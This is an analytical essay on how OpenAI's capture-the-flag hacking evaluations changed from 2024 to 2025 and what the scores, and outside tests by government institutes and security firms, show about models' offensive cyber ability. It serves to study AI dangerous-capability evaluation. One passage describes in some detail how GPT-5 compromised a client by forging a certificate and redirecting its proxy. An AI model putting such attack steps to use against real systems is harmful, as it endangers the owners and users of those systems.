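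The claim is more accurate about flags than about hacking skill. More effort might well recover more flags, but a looked-up answer, a remembered solution or an exposed flag can raise a score above what the model's skill alone would earn. A score of 60% could therefore understate what a determined attacker would get out of the model and still overstate the share of challenges it solved by hacking.

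## Scores on the original challenges, September 2024 to April 2025

Between September 2024 and April 2025, the best score OpenAI published without web browsing rose from 7.3% to 59% on the professional tier and from 43% to 89% on the high-school tier. Some of the increase came from changes in the testing, and newer models didn't always score higher. o1 did worse than the preview version it replaced, and GPT-4.5 solved almost none of the professional challenges a month after the much smaller o3-mini had solved a fifth of them.

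| Model | System card | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, near-final version | September 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final version | September 2024 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, tested again | December 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 61% | 21% | 21% |
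| Deep research, without browsing | February 2025 | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| Deep research, with browsing | February 2025 | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 53% | 16% | 2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 89% | 68% | 59% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 80% | 55% | 41% |

All scores are pass@12. Contamination inflated the scores for deep research with browsing, so they aren't comparable with the others.

### Changes in the testing

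The three rows for o1-preview show that scores can differ widely under the same model name. In September 2024 OpenAI gave the near-final version's scores as its main result and mentioned the final version's in the next sentence, calling the difference a "nontrivial uplift". The last stretch of training had added 16 points on the high-school tier. The 26.7% score for o1-preview comes from the near-final version, which the public never used.

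OpenAI published new o1-preview scores three months later, after updating its evaluation method. They were 7 points higher on the high-school tier, 9 on the professional tier and 25 on the collegiate tier, where the old score was zero. OpenAI nevertheless described the new scores as differing only "slightly" from the old ones.

Luck is unlikely to explain the collegiate change. If the tier had 20 challenges and o1-preview had a 25% chance of solving each one within twelve attempts, it would have failed all 20 only about 0.3% of the time. OpenAI didn't say what it had changed, but the change also more than doubled the professional score of o1-preview, which was already on sale. Both cards used the same number of attempts and the same limit of 60 rounds of tool use, so the cause must be something else, perhaps the prompts, the harness or the challenges themselves.

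By the time it tested o3-mini, OpenAI had also fixed the startup problems and other bugs in under 10% of the challenges, but it didn't retest the older models. It took the scores for o1 and earlier models from their own system cards and included them "for reference only". In February, OpenAI added that the reused scores for o1 and GPT-4o might be too low.

A model can't solve a challenge that fails to start, so repairing one can't lower its score. If the repairs were spread evenly over the tiers, they could have raised each score by at most 10 points, and only if the model solved every repaired challenge. o3-mini beat o1 by 15 points on the high-school tier and by 8 on each of the others. Repairs probably don't account for the whole high-school lead, but they could account for much of the lead on the other two tiers.

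One comparison in the deep research card doesn't match the published scores. OpenAI wrote that deep research, even without browsing, scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the collegiate challenges, but deep research's 55% is more than four times o1's 13%. It is about 2.6 times o3-mini's 21%, so OpenAI may have named the wrong model, or it may have used an o1 score that it hadn't published in the text of the earlier card.

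Comparisons are most reliable between models tested at about the same time. o1 and the second run of o1-preview appear in the same system card and were apparently tested the same way. The scores from o3-mini onwards all come from the repaired challenges, although OpenAI moved from 12 rollouts per challenge to 16 in February, which may have raised later scores a little. Among these scores, the professional result rose from 21% to 59% in about three months. The September figures are a much less useful starting point, because the change of method alone would have raised them.

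### Why o1 scored below o1-preview

o1 was supposed to be the finished version of o1-preview, yet it scored 4 points lower on the high-school tier, 12 lower on the collegiate tier and 3 lower on the professional tier. OpenAI put the gap down largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following.

Command formatting can matter a lot in this kind of test because the harness only runs commands written in the expected form. A model that gets the form wrong wastes one of its 60 rounds, so it can run out of rounds even if it has correctly identified the weakness.

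In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi quotes a further reason from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. According to Roon, OpenAI had run the tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint (a saved version from partway through training) that followed instructions less well, and the released o1 was better than the preview in every way that mattered. If so, the December scores are for an earlier version of o1 than the one released. thezvi objected that the card was supposed to check the model people were about to use. He asked OpenAI which parts of the card applied to the released model and had no substantive answer two days later.

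METR had similar trouble with o1. It estimated that about 70% of the failures in its own tests were probably spurious, including failures to use the supplied tools correctly.

The best evidence comes from the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes, which tested o1 before its release. The US institute became CAISI in 2025. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that the version they received had problems with calling tools and formatting its output. They changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and tried these changes on separate practice tasks before the full test.

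The US institute then ran o1 and four other models on the 40 public challenges in Cybench, with ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt:

| Model | Solved in ten attempts | Average for a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 45% | 34.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 35% | 29.8% |
| o1-preview | 35% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 32.5% | 26.2% |
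| GPT-4o | 27.5% | 21.0% |

o1 beat o1-preview here, 18 challenges to 14, the reverse of OpenAI's result. Because both models faced the same challenges, comparing them challenge by challenge gives stronger evidence than comparing their scores, which each have a standard error of about 8 points. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, and four that o1-preview didn't. If the two were equally good, and each challenge that only one of them solved were equally likely to go to either, a 4–0 split in one direction or the other would occur one time in eight. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that o1 was the better hacker.

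Three of those four were cryptography challenges that no other model solved. o1 solved one of the three in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one, so part of its lead depended on having many attempts. The US institute also found that o1 kept solving challenges late in its message allowance, when the other models had mostly stopped. OpenAI's limit of 60 rounds may therefore have lowered o1's score more than o1-preview's.

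o1 did less well in the UK institute's tests. The institute used 47 challenges, 15 from the public CSAW contest and 32 written privately, and had experts rate their difficulty. At the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, meant to match someone with one to three years of professional experience, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 46%. (The technical report's opening list also gives 46% for o1, but its detailed results and the separate summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both give 36%.) At the level below, meant for technical people without security training, the scores were 79% and 90%. The institute treated o1 as within the margin of error of the best models, and o1-preview matched o1 on some groups of challenges.

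Together, the outside tests suggest that o1 was at least as good as o1-preview once testers had worked around its poor tool use. OpenAI seems to have measured a lower score because it tested an unfinished version of o1 in a harness that tolerated few mistakes.

The Cybench results also give a rough idea of how difficult a challenge o1 could solve. It solved all 11 challenges that the first human team had solved in 11 minutes or less, and 7 of the 29 that had taken longer. The slowest of those 7 had taken people 75 minutes, and o1 solved none of the 16 that had taken longer than that. MOTP, the challenge with the carelessly checked one-time codes, took the first team 52 minutes, and o1 solved it in one attempt out of ten.

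These figures show that it is risky to compare "professional" scores from different collections. GPT-4o solved 27.5% of Cybench's professional-level challenges but only 1% of OpenAI's, with ten attempts at each challenge in both tests. o1 solved 45% of Cybench's and 13% of OpenAI's. Either OpenAI's challenges were much harder on average or its setup got less out of the models. The setup was probably at least part of the reason, given the repaired bugs and the jump in o1-preview's score.

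### GPT-4.5's collapse on the professional tier

On the high-school tier, GPT-4.5 was ahead of o1. On the professional tier, it was barely ahead of GPT-4o.

OpenAI gave no reason for this pattern. It said that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model at the time and had more world knowledge than its predecessors, but it wasn't a reasoning model like o1.

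That difference probably explains most of the pattern. A high-school challenge often depends on recognising a standard weakness, and a model trained on a lot of security writing will recognise many of them. A professional challenge is more likely to require several steps in the right order and to involve dead ends. In its September 2024 system card, OpenAI named planning and backtracking as the skills that had limited AI in hacking. It also found that o1-preview and o1-mini were better than GPT-4o at breaking a task into parts and revising a failed plan.

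The scores fit this account. GPT-4.5 and the second run of o1-preview were only 3 points apart on the high-school tier, but o1-preview's solve rate on the professional challenges was eight times GPT-4.5's. METR's results for an early version of GPT-4.5 also fit it. On general computer tasks, the model had a "time horizon" of about 30 minutes, meaning it completed half of the tasks that take people that long, and METR placed it between GPT-4o and o1.

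Refusals could be another cause. The released GPT-4.5 scored 0% on OpenAI's long-form questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer. But refusals would explain the pattern here only if GPT-4.5 refused professional challenges far more often than high-school ones, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that. A small tier could also exaggerate the pattern. In a tier of 50 professional challenges, 2% is a single success, and two more would have raised the score to 6%, still well below o1's.

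### The jump to o3 and o4-mini

o3 beat o3-mini by 28 points on the high-school tier, 47 on the collegiate tier and 38 on the professional tier. o4-mini, a smaller model, made gains of 19, 34 and 20 points. OpenAI credited two things: better use of tools, and the ability to make use of long rollouts.

Most of the improvement from o3-mini to o3 came in February 2025 with deep research, which ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had optimised for web browsing. Without browsing, deep research scored 82% on the high-school challenges, 55% on the collegiate and 47% on the professional. Each score is between two thirds and three quarters of the way from o3-mini's to o3's. o4-mini's scores are close to deep research's, and identical on the collegiate tier.

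OpenAI's other tests support the explanation about tools. In one, models have to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini did badly there because it followed instructions poorly and was confused about how to specify tools. In the cyber range that OpenAI introduced with o3, earlier models struggled even when they received part of the solution as code, which they didn't always read properly. o3 and o4-mini kept to the objective and could run complicated commands through a remote connection.

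o3-mini's scores, like o1's, may therefore understate how much it knew about hacking. Some of the rise to o3 would then come from removing a handicap, with less of it due to new insight into security. From the point of view of risk the distinction matters little, since an attacker needs a model that can carry out its ideas. It does matter for anyone who wants to extend the trend, because a model can only learn to format its commands correctly once.

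Long rollouts help because a model that can keep track of what it has tried has more chances to recover from a wrong turn. OpenAI's system cards up to o3-mini gave a limit of 60 rounds of tool use, but those from deep research onwards mention no limit. If OpenAI raised or dropped the limit in February, that change accounts for part of the gain. It can't have been enough by itself, since GPT-4.5's card described the test the same way and the model solved 2% of the professional challenges. OpenAI reported no run of o3 with a short limit, or of o3-mini with a more forgiving harness, that would show how much each factor contributed.

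Pattern Labs, which later tested GPT-5, also found that o3 solved several challenges that o3-mini had not. Its results ranked the two new models less clearly than OpenAI's did, because o3 solved more of the easy challenges (16 of 19, against 14 for o4-mini) but fewer of the medium ones (7 of 13, against 9). Neither solved any of the 4 hard challenges. Pattern Labs also found that the model sometimes treated a small setback as a serious failure and abandoned its whole strategy, so its ability to use a long rollout was evidently still inconsistent.

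### How near each tier came to its ceiling

A test nears its ceiling when so little of it remains unsolved that a much better model could score only slightly higher. A high score suggests this, but only if the model achieved it using the skill the test is meant to measure. It also helps to check whether models that perform differently on other tests still get different scores on this one.

Broken challenges can keep the maximum possible score below 100%. But OpenAI had checked that deep research could, in principle, solve every challenge without browsing, so 100% should have been achievable.

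| Tier | o3, without browsing | Left unsolved by o3 | o3's lead over o4-mini | Deep research, with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 89% | 11% | 9 points | 92% |
| Collegiate | 68% | 32% | 13 points | 91% |
| Professional | 59% | 41% | 18 points | 70% |

The high-school tier was close to its ceiling but hadn't reached it, since o3 and o4-mini still got different scores. o3 had beaten o3-mini by 28 points, but a similar improvement over o3 could have raised the score by at most 11 points, or about two challenges in a tier of 20.

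The shrinking room for improvement also distorts the apparent speed of progress. From deep research without browsing to o3, the score rose by only 7 points on the high-school tier, compared with 13 on the collegiate tier and 12 on the professional tier. But the high-school tier improved most when measured by the reduction in failed challenges, which was 39%, compared with 29% for collegiate and 23% for professional.

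Scoring by pass@12 brought results closer to the maximum. Deep research with browsing solved 92% of the high-school challenges within twelve attempts but only 62.9% in a single attempt, even with the contaminated attempts included. Single-attempt scoring would have left plenty of room for a more reliable model to score higher.

**Collegiate.** Only deep research with browsing came close to solving every challenge, and contamination accounts for much of that score. Removing the contaminated attempts lowered the model's single-attempt score by almost 18 points, the largest drop on any tier. OpenAI didn't publish a corrected pass@12, so the model's 55% score without browsing is the best available guide to what it could do by itself. o3 scored 68%, leaving about a third of the challenges unsolved.

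**Professional.** Scores in this tier were far below the maximum. o3 failed 41% of the challenges, and even deep research with browsing, which had help from write-ups, failed 30%. The difference between o3 and o4-mini was also clearest in this tier.

OpenAI didn't call any of the three tiers saturated in its commentary on these scores, although it used the word for other tests in the same cards. In April 2025 it said that a set of 18 coding questions from its own job interviews seemed to be saturated, because o3 and o4-mini got near-perfect scores. In January and again in April it said that its long-form questions about biological threats were reaching saturation. Its stated evidence was that versions of o3 and o4-mini without safety training scored above 20% in every category, so here it seems to have meant that OpenAI could learn little more from the test about whether the models could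 produce such information, even if scores could still rise a lot.

The high-school tier had arguably been uninformative about cybersecurity risk from the start. OpenAI was already leaving it out of its risk evaluations in September 2024, when the best model solved 43% of it. In August 2025, after replacing the original set, OpenAI stopped reporting the tier for its gpt-oss models because the challenges were "too easy to meaningfully provide signal" on cybersecurity risks. That judgement would have been just as reasonable when the top score was 43% as when it was 89%.

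In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it would expand its library of capture-the-flag challenges, partly because deep research had done so well on the existing ones. It still considered the challenges a useful but incomplete signal of risk.

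## The harder challenges of July 2025 and GPT-5's flat result

In July 2025, OpenAI replaced its original challenges with a harder set, and the scores of its existing models fell sharply. GPT-5, released three weeks later, did no better than o3 on the new challenges. Testers outside OpenAI, who used other challenges or gave the model more help, mostly judged it more favorably.

### What OpenAI changed

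OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced the July 2025 set. OpenAI added more recent challenges, balanced challenge types across the difficulty levels, and removed tasks that were trivial or didn't test meaningful hacking skills. It kept the three tiers and the pass@12 scoring, and still used only public challenges. OpenAI described the set as "refactored", so some of the original challenges may remain.

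Each change could have lowered scores for a different reason. Removing trivial tasks lowers a model's percentage even if the other challenges stay the same. Newer challenges may be harder, but their solutions are also less likely to be in a model's training data. Lee and colleagues faced the same two possible explanations when models did worse in live contests than on old challenges. Balancing the challenge types would lower a model's score if a tier had previously included many challenges in its best category. OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed.

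According to OpenAI, models score "roughly 30–50% lower" on the new set. This could mean a relative fall, in which a score of 60% drops by half to 30%, or a fall in percentage points, in which 60% drops by 50 points to 10%. The two readings give very different results when applied to the April 2025 scores:

| Model and tier | Original set | After a relative fall of 30–50% | After a fall of 30–50 points |
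|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high school | 89% | 45–62% | 39–59% |
| o3, collegiate | 68% | 34–48% | 18–38% |
| o3, professional | 59% | 30–41% | 9–29% |
| o4-mini, professional | 41% | 21–29% | 11% at most |

The last two columns are calculations, not published scores. OpenAI put the actual results in a chart and gave no percentages in the text.

The relative reading is more plausible. o4-mini couldn't have lost 50 points from a score of 41%, and a loss of 30 would have left it with 11%. OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT agent performed comparably to both o3 and o4-mini at every level, which is easier to believe if their scores were fairly close. But "roughly 30–50%" may be a loose summary of several models and tiers, so any single score could lie outside the range.

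### What makes two scores comparable

A difference between two scores is good evidence of a difference between two models only if both were tested on the same challenges, with the same number of attempts, harness and tools. Tools alone can make a large difference, as deep research's inflated scores with web browsing show.

The number of attempts caused a smaller discrepancy in the results from OpenAI's cyber range, an emulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. In July, ChatGPT agent failed one of the simpler scenarios in all 16 attempts. In August, OpenAI gave it 30 attempts and it succeeded once. A model with a 1-in-30 chance of success would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time, so the agent could have got the August result without improving.

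A model's scores in different reports are also only comparable if they come from the same version. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that its comparison figures for models already in use came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from the figures published at launch.

To account for the change of challenges, OpenAI re-ran o3 and o4-mini on the July 2025 set. It again focused on results without browsing. The re-run gives later models a baseline on the same challenges, so if a new model beats o3's score, easier challenges can't be the reason. The difference could still be due to chance, especially when it is small.

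The July card gives no new results for o1, GPT-4.5 or deep research, however, and their old scores can't be reliably converted to the harder set, because removing easy challenges can lower models' scores by different proportions. For example, if an original tier had 50 challenges, ten of them trivial, a strong model might solve the trivial ones and 20 others, scoring 60%, while a weak model solved only the trivial ones, scoring 20%. Removing the ten trivial challenges would lower the strong model's score to 50% and the weak model's to zero.

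### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 on the new set

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3. It combines deep research's ability to search and write reports with a visual browser and a command line. GPT-5 is a combination of models, including a fast one for most questions and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI presented gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. OpenAI's capture-the-flag commentary covers this model and its smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini.

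| Tier | ChatGPT agent compared with o3 | GPT-5 reasoning models compared with earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| High school | Slightly lower | Not discussed |
| Collegiate | Slightly higher | No improvement; ChatGPT agent highest |
| Professional | Slightly lower | No improvement; o3 highest |

ChatGPT agent's result isn't surprising, because the model was closely related to o3 and was tested without browsing, one of the main differences between them. OpenAI concluded that there was "minimal capability difference" between the two.

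OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini performed similarly on the capture-the-flag challenges and didn't appear to improve on earlier releases. This result is harder to explain, since OpenAI presented GPT-5 as better than its predecessors on general benchmarks and real-world questions.

The text of the August card gives no percentage for this result. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a December post announcing new safeguards, gives capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, but doesn't specify the difficulty tier.

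GPT-5's score is almost certainly from the professional tier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) announced a focus on professional challenges and reported no other tier, so the 76% must be a professional score. OpenAI would have had little reason to compare it with GPT-5's score on a different tier. A week after the December post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) also used the professional test to show progress over time, and described a sharp jump starting with the model after GPT-5.

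### Why 59% and 27% don't show a decline

o3 scored 59% on the professional tier in April 2025, and GPT-5 scored 27% in August. Someone who put the two figures side by side would conclude that OpenAI's newest model had lost more than half of its predecessor's hacking ability in four months.

But o3's 59% comes from the original set and GPT-5's 27% from the July 2025 set. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) describes OpenAI's chart of results on the new challenges as showing both GPT-5 reasoning models "slightly below" o3. If GPT-5 scored 27%, o3 probably scored around 30%, which is also the bottom of the range that a relative fall would give. Nearly all of the apparent 32-point decline therefore comes from the change of challenges.

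The same mistake can also hide progress. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% is only 17 points above the 59% that o3 scored seven months earlier, but the later model was tested on much harder challenges.

The remaining difference between GPT-5 and o3 is perhaps a few points on one set of challenges. OpenAI's text gives no confidence interval for it, and in a small tier it could amount to one or two challenges. This isn't enough evidence to show that GPT-5 was worse, but it does suggest that GPT-5 wasn't much better, at least on these challenges and in this harness.

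### Pattern Labs' tests

Pattern Labs, the security company that had tested o3, also tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and found that it had improved. The company gave the model 50 turns per challenge, ran each challenge several times, and used elicitation techniques meant to bring out the model's best performance.

GPT-5 solved 25 of 36 challenges, close to the 23 of 36 that o3 had solved earlier, and neither model solved any of the 4 hard ones. The numbers of easy and medium challenges differed slightly between the two tests, so the two sets can't have been identical.

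Pattern Labs also based its finding on GPT-5 solving several challenges that o3 had failed, doing better on those that both models could solve, and getting further on hard challenges that it didn't finish. OpenAI's pass@12 would miss much of this, because it hardly rises once a model is fairly good at a challenge, and partial progress doesn't count.

The types of challenge differed as well. GPT-5's average success rate was 51% on evasion (avoiding detection by security systems) and 49% on simulated network attacks, but only 35% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The vulnerability challenges, which include reverse engineering and cryptography, are the closest to OpenAI's own capture-the-flag challenges. A model that got better at avoiding detection or moving through a network might hardly improve its score on OpenAI's challenges.

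GPT-5 solved one challenge that o3 had failed. The flag was on a client machine that regularly contacted a web server through a proxy, which relays traffic. The client read the proxy's address from an open file store on the network. The same store held the client's logs and a private key for issuing certificates, the digital credentials that computers use to check a server's identity. GPT-5 first attacked the client directly and failed. It then searched the stored files and worked out from the logs that the client would send any file the server requested during login. It issued itself a certificate in the real server's name, set up a fake proxy and server, changed the proxy address in the file store so that the client would connect to GPT-5's machine, and requested the flag.

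GPT-5 didn't reach this standard consistently. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) described cases in which the model identified the right approach but didn't follow it, sometimes because it judged the approach unlikely to work. The model also tried simpler ideas that didn't work. By November 2025, the company's suite included more medium and hard challenges, and GPT-5 had solved 11 of 17 medium challenges and 1 of 6 hard ones.

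Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. It therefore agreed with OpenAI that the model was not yet very dangerous, but disagreed about whether the model had improved.

### GPT-5 in live competitions

Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking, entered GPT-5 in three live contests and reported the results in *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025). The contest organisers wrote new challenges for each one, so the model couldn't have memorised the solutions.

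| Contest | GPT-5's place | Share of teams it beat |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifiers | 25th of 368 | 93% |
| CorCTF | 49th of 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF qualifiers | 43rd of 518 | 92% |

At ASIS, one of the year's most highly rated contests, GPT-5 finished between teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. One cryptography challenge there required recovering a secret key from 19 signed messages. GPT-5 found that the random noise meant to hide the key contained slightly more zeros than ones, and it combined enough data to reveal the key. Of the 368 teams, 32 solved this challenge. GPT-5 Pro, a setting that uses more computation on each question, took 35 minutes. The fastest human team took 25 minutes and the median successful team almost six hours, but the clock started when the organisers published the challenge, and some teams were probably working on other things or asleep.

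These rankings are consistent with a professional score of 27%. GPT-5 solved ten challenges in the three contests combined, an average of just over three per contest. The ASIS ranking counts every team that solved at least one challenge, presumably including many beginners, so a team can rank well without solving most of the challenges.

GPT-5 also had more help than in OpenAI's tests. The researchers either pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. When ChatGPT got an answer wrong, they showed it the error message, and it fixed the mistake in one try. They used GPT-5 Pro for the three solutions they describe in detail. OpenAI hadn't rerun its safety tests on GPT-5 Pro because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a good enough proxy.

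The contests are good evidence that GPT-5 could solve some difficult, unfamiliar problems, but weak evidence that it was better than o3. Reworr and colleagues didn't enter o3 under the same conditions, so o3 might have matched GPT-5's 25th place at ASIS or finished much lower.

### GPT-5 inside XBOW's system

XBOW sells automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a client's systems with permission to find their weak points. Its system gives a model tools designed for language models, divides the work among agents that specialise in different kinds of vulnerability, and has a coordinator that decides which leads to follow. A week after GPT-5's release, the company reported much better results with the new model:

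- The success rate on its internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%.
- In a run against real websites, the system broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.
- The median successful attack took 17 steps, down from 24.
- In tests for flaws that expose private files, 18% of the old system's findings had been false alarms. With GPT-5 there were none.

De Moor and Ziegler, who wrote up the results for XBOW, attribute them to the combination of GPT-5 and their platform. They argue that a model that looks modest by itself can be far stronger inside a good system, and they don't dispute OpenAI's scores.

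XBOW's experiment doesn't really test that argument. The company kept its system and swapped the model, so the gain shows that GPT-5 worked better in it than the models it replaced, a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. To measure the system's contribution, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same tasks with and without the system. For GPT-5 alone, the company relied on OpenAI's results, which come from different challenges.

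The old system didn't use o3 either, so the doubled performance in the title isn't a doubling over o3. De Moor and Ziegler say only that they "didn't get much joy out of o3", and give no figures. If o3 did badly in their system, GPT-5 was a substantial improvement there that didn't show up in OpenAI's harness. De Moor and Ziegler noticed that GPT-5 could write long, correct sequences of commands that gathered information and acted on it in a single step, whereas early reasoning models had tended to theorise about a target instead of exploring it.

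XBOW also has a commercial interest in claiming that its platform brings out abilities others miss. It chose the benchmark and published only summary figures. The two runs in the website comparison were about a week apart, and live targets can change in that time. Still, a gain from 55% to 79% is large, and XBOW had nothing obvious to gain by favouring GPT-5 over other companies' models. The result deserves some weight, though less than a controlled comparison with o3 would.

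### Training a model on the challenges

If a better system can bring out hidden ability, more training might too. Wallace and colleagues tested this by retraining gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two downloadable models. They simulated an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

The model was trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to success as a model practises tasks. It practised on 264 challenges from outside the professional tier, using a command line and a web browser that blocked sites containing solutions.

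The training made little difference. The professional score rose slightly but stayed within the confidence interval of the original model's score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a version of the same experiment, in which the retrained model finished 3 percentage points below o3.

Wallace and colleagues also tried teaching the model with successful attempts by a forerunner of o3. In another experiment, they had it propose several commands at each step and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four points.

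They then estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges, using the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and k is the number of attempts. If α is 1, every attempt is a fresh chance. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and further attempts help less. Suppose that a model solved 25% of the challenges within 12 attempts. With α at 1, it would reach 75% after about 58 attempts. Wallace and colleagues' fitted curve put the figure for gpt-oss at 367. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code offline, but would risk detection by doing so against a live system.

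These results count against the idea that OpenAI's ordinary tests missed a lot of hacking skill that a little specialised training would bring out. Refusals weren't holding the models back either, since gpt-oss never refused these tasks and o3 refused 0.7% of the time. But gpt-oss is a different model from GPT-5, and it had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning before the experiment. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their harness was simple, and that systems which split a task among several agents had done better in other studies.

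Outside reviewers had recommended applying the pick-the-best method to all the evaluations. OpenAI declined because it had tried the method in some tests and expected little further improvement from it.

### Better elicitation or a better model?

Elicitation and capability are hard to separate because a model's score always depends on some harness. The cleanest test would run o3 and GPT-5 on the same challenges, first in a simple harness and then in an advanced one. If both models improved by the same amount, the advanced harness would just be better. If GPT-5 improved much more, it had abilities that the simple harness couldn't bring out. OpenAI has published the simple-harness results for both models. XBOW comes closest to providing the advanced-harness results, but its results don't include a score for o3.

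*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviews several public benchmarks and finds that, in every one, putting a model in an agent harness makes more difference than moving to the next generation of model. The gains from a harness are largest for web challenges, XBOW's speciality, and smallest for cryptography that requires new mathematics. OpenAI's tests already used a harness, so this doesn't show how much a better one would have helped GPT-5.

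Several testers noticed, however, that the models lacked persistence. Irregular saw GPT-5 abandon correct approaches. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed time poorly, had trouble with tools and gave up too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. In OpenAI's cyber range, gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than the larger gpt-5-thinking, probably because it kept working for longer. Models that give up early would benefit from a system that sends them back to a promising lead, as XBOW's coordinator does, or from a person who shows them the error message, as Reworr and colleagues did.

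In July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, the blog AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, called the elicitation in ChatGPT agent's cyber and AI research tests "dubious". *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, another post on the blog, asks for better elicitation but accepts that it would take companies more effort than explaining how they interpret their results.

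GPT-5 was therefore probably a better hacker than o3, but nobody has measured the difference well. Pattern Labs provides the strongest evidence, since it tested both models and didn't rely on its own product to get the result. Its findings point to a moderate improvement, much of it in reliability. XBOW's results suggest a larger improvement for web attacks inside a specialised system. OpenAI's flat score can also be accurate, because pass@12 misses many gains in reliability and the harness was fairly basic.

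The professional score began to rise sharply with the next model, GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained further for long programming tasks. This fits the view that GPT-5 was limited more by how it approached tasks than by what it knew about security, although further training can add new abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

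## Professional scores alone: the later GPT-5 models

OpenAI stopped publishing high-school and collegiate results in autumn 2025, while its models' professional scores were rising fast. GPT-5 scored 27% on the professional challenges in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In April 2026, OpenAI described the professional challenges as saturated too.

### The end of three-tier reporting

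In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, dated 18 November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "historically" reported all three levels but would now focus on the professional one. It said this was because models had become more capable and it had invested in more rigorous benchmarks.

The future tense ("we will focus on professional CTFs") suggests that the decision was new. OpenAI's list of recent changes to the hacking tests also has no entries between GPT-5 in August and the November launch. GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1 came out in that interval, so OpenAI may have dropped the lower tiers slightly earlier, but they were gone by 18 November.

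The overview table in the November card labels the test "Capture the Flag (Professional)" but still describes it as a test of whether models can solve high-school, collegiate and professional challenges. The same mismatch appears a month later in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card of February 2026, OpenAI narrowed the description to professional challenges.

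The first reason is convincing for the high-school tier, which OpenAI had already called too easy in its work on gpt-oss. It is less convincing for the collegiate tier, because o3 had left about a third of the original challenges unsolved and the July 2025 set was harder. Still, a model that solves 76% of the professional challenges would probably solve most of the collegiate ones.

Irregular similarly ran only its medium and hard challenges when it tested GPT-5.2-Codex in December. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had each solved 17 of the 18 easy ones.

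### What the lower tiers could have shown

Easier challenges are useful for comparing weaker models. GPT-4.5 was barely ahead of GPT-4o on the original professional challenges. The gap was clear only in the high-school tier, where GPT-4.5 scored 53% and GPT-4o scored 19%.

The lack of high-school and collegiate scores matters less than it used to, because OpenAI's smaller models have improved so much. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Luna, the cheapest model in the family, scores higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking on a new set of professional-level challenges, so it doesn't need to be tested on easier ones.

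The lower tiers also helped check the testing itself. When o1 scored below o1-preview on all three tiers, this suggested a general problem such as poor tool use. A fall on the professional tier alone would have been harder to interpret. A nearly saturated tier is especially useful for this check. If a new model solved only 60% of the high-school challenges where its predecessors had solved 90%, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the harness or the model's formatting.

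OpenAI may still run the easier challenges for such checks without publishing the results. Leaving those results out removed little information about severe risk, because a model that could attack well-defended targets would be far beyond high-school challenges. The published history was also short, since OpenAI had discussed collegiate results on the July 2025 set in only two rounds of testing, for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

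### Professional scores on the July 2025 set

OpenAI has published few percentages for the later models outside its charts. The 27% and 76% come from the December post by OpenAI on cyber resilience. For most of the other models, the text of the cards only ranks the results:

| System card | Model | Professional result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 27% |
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% |
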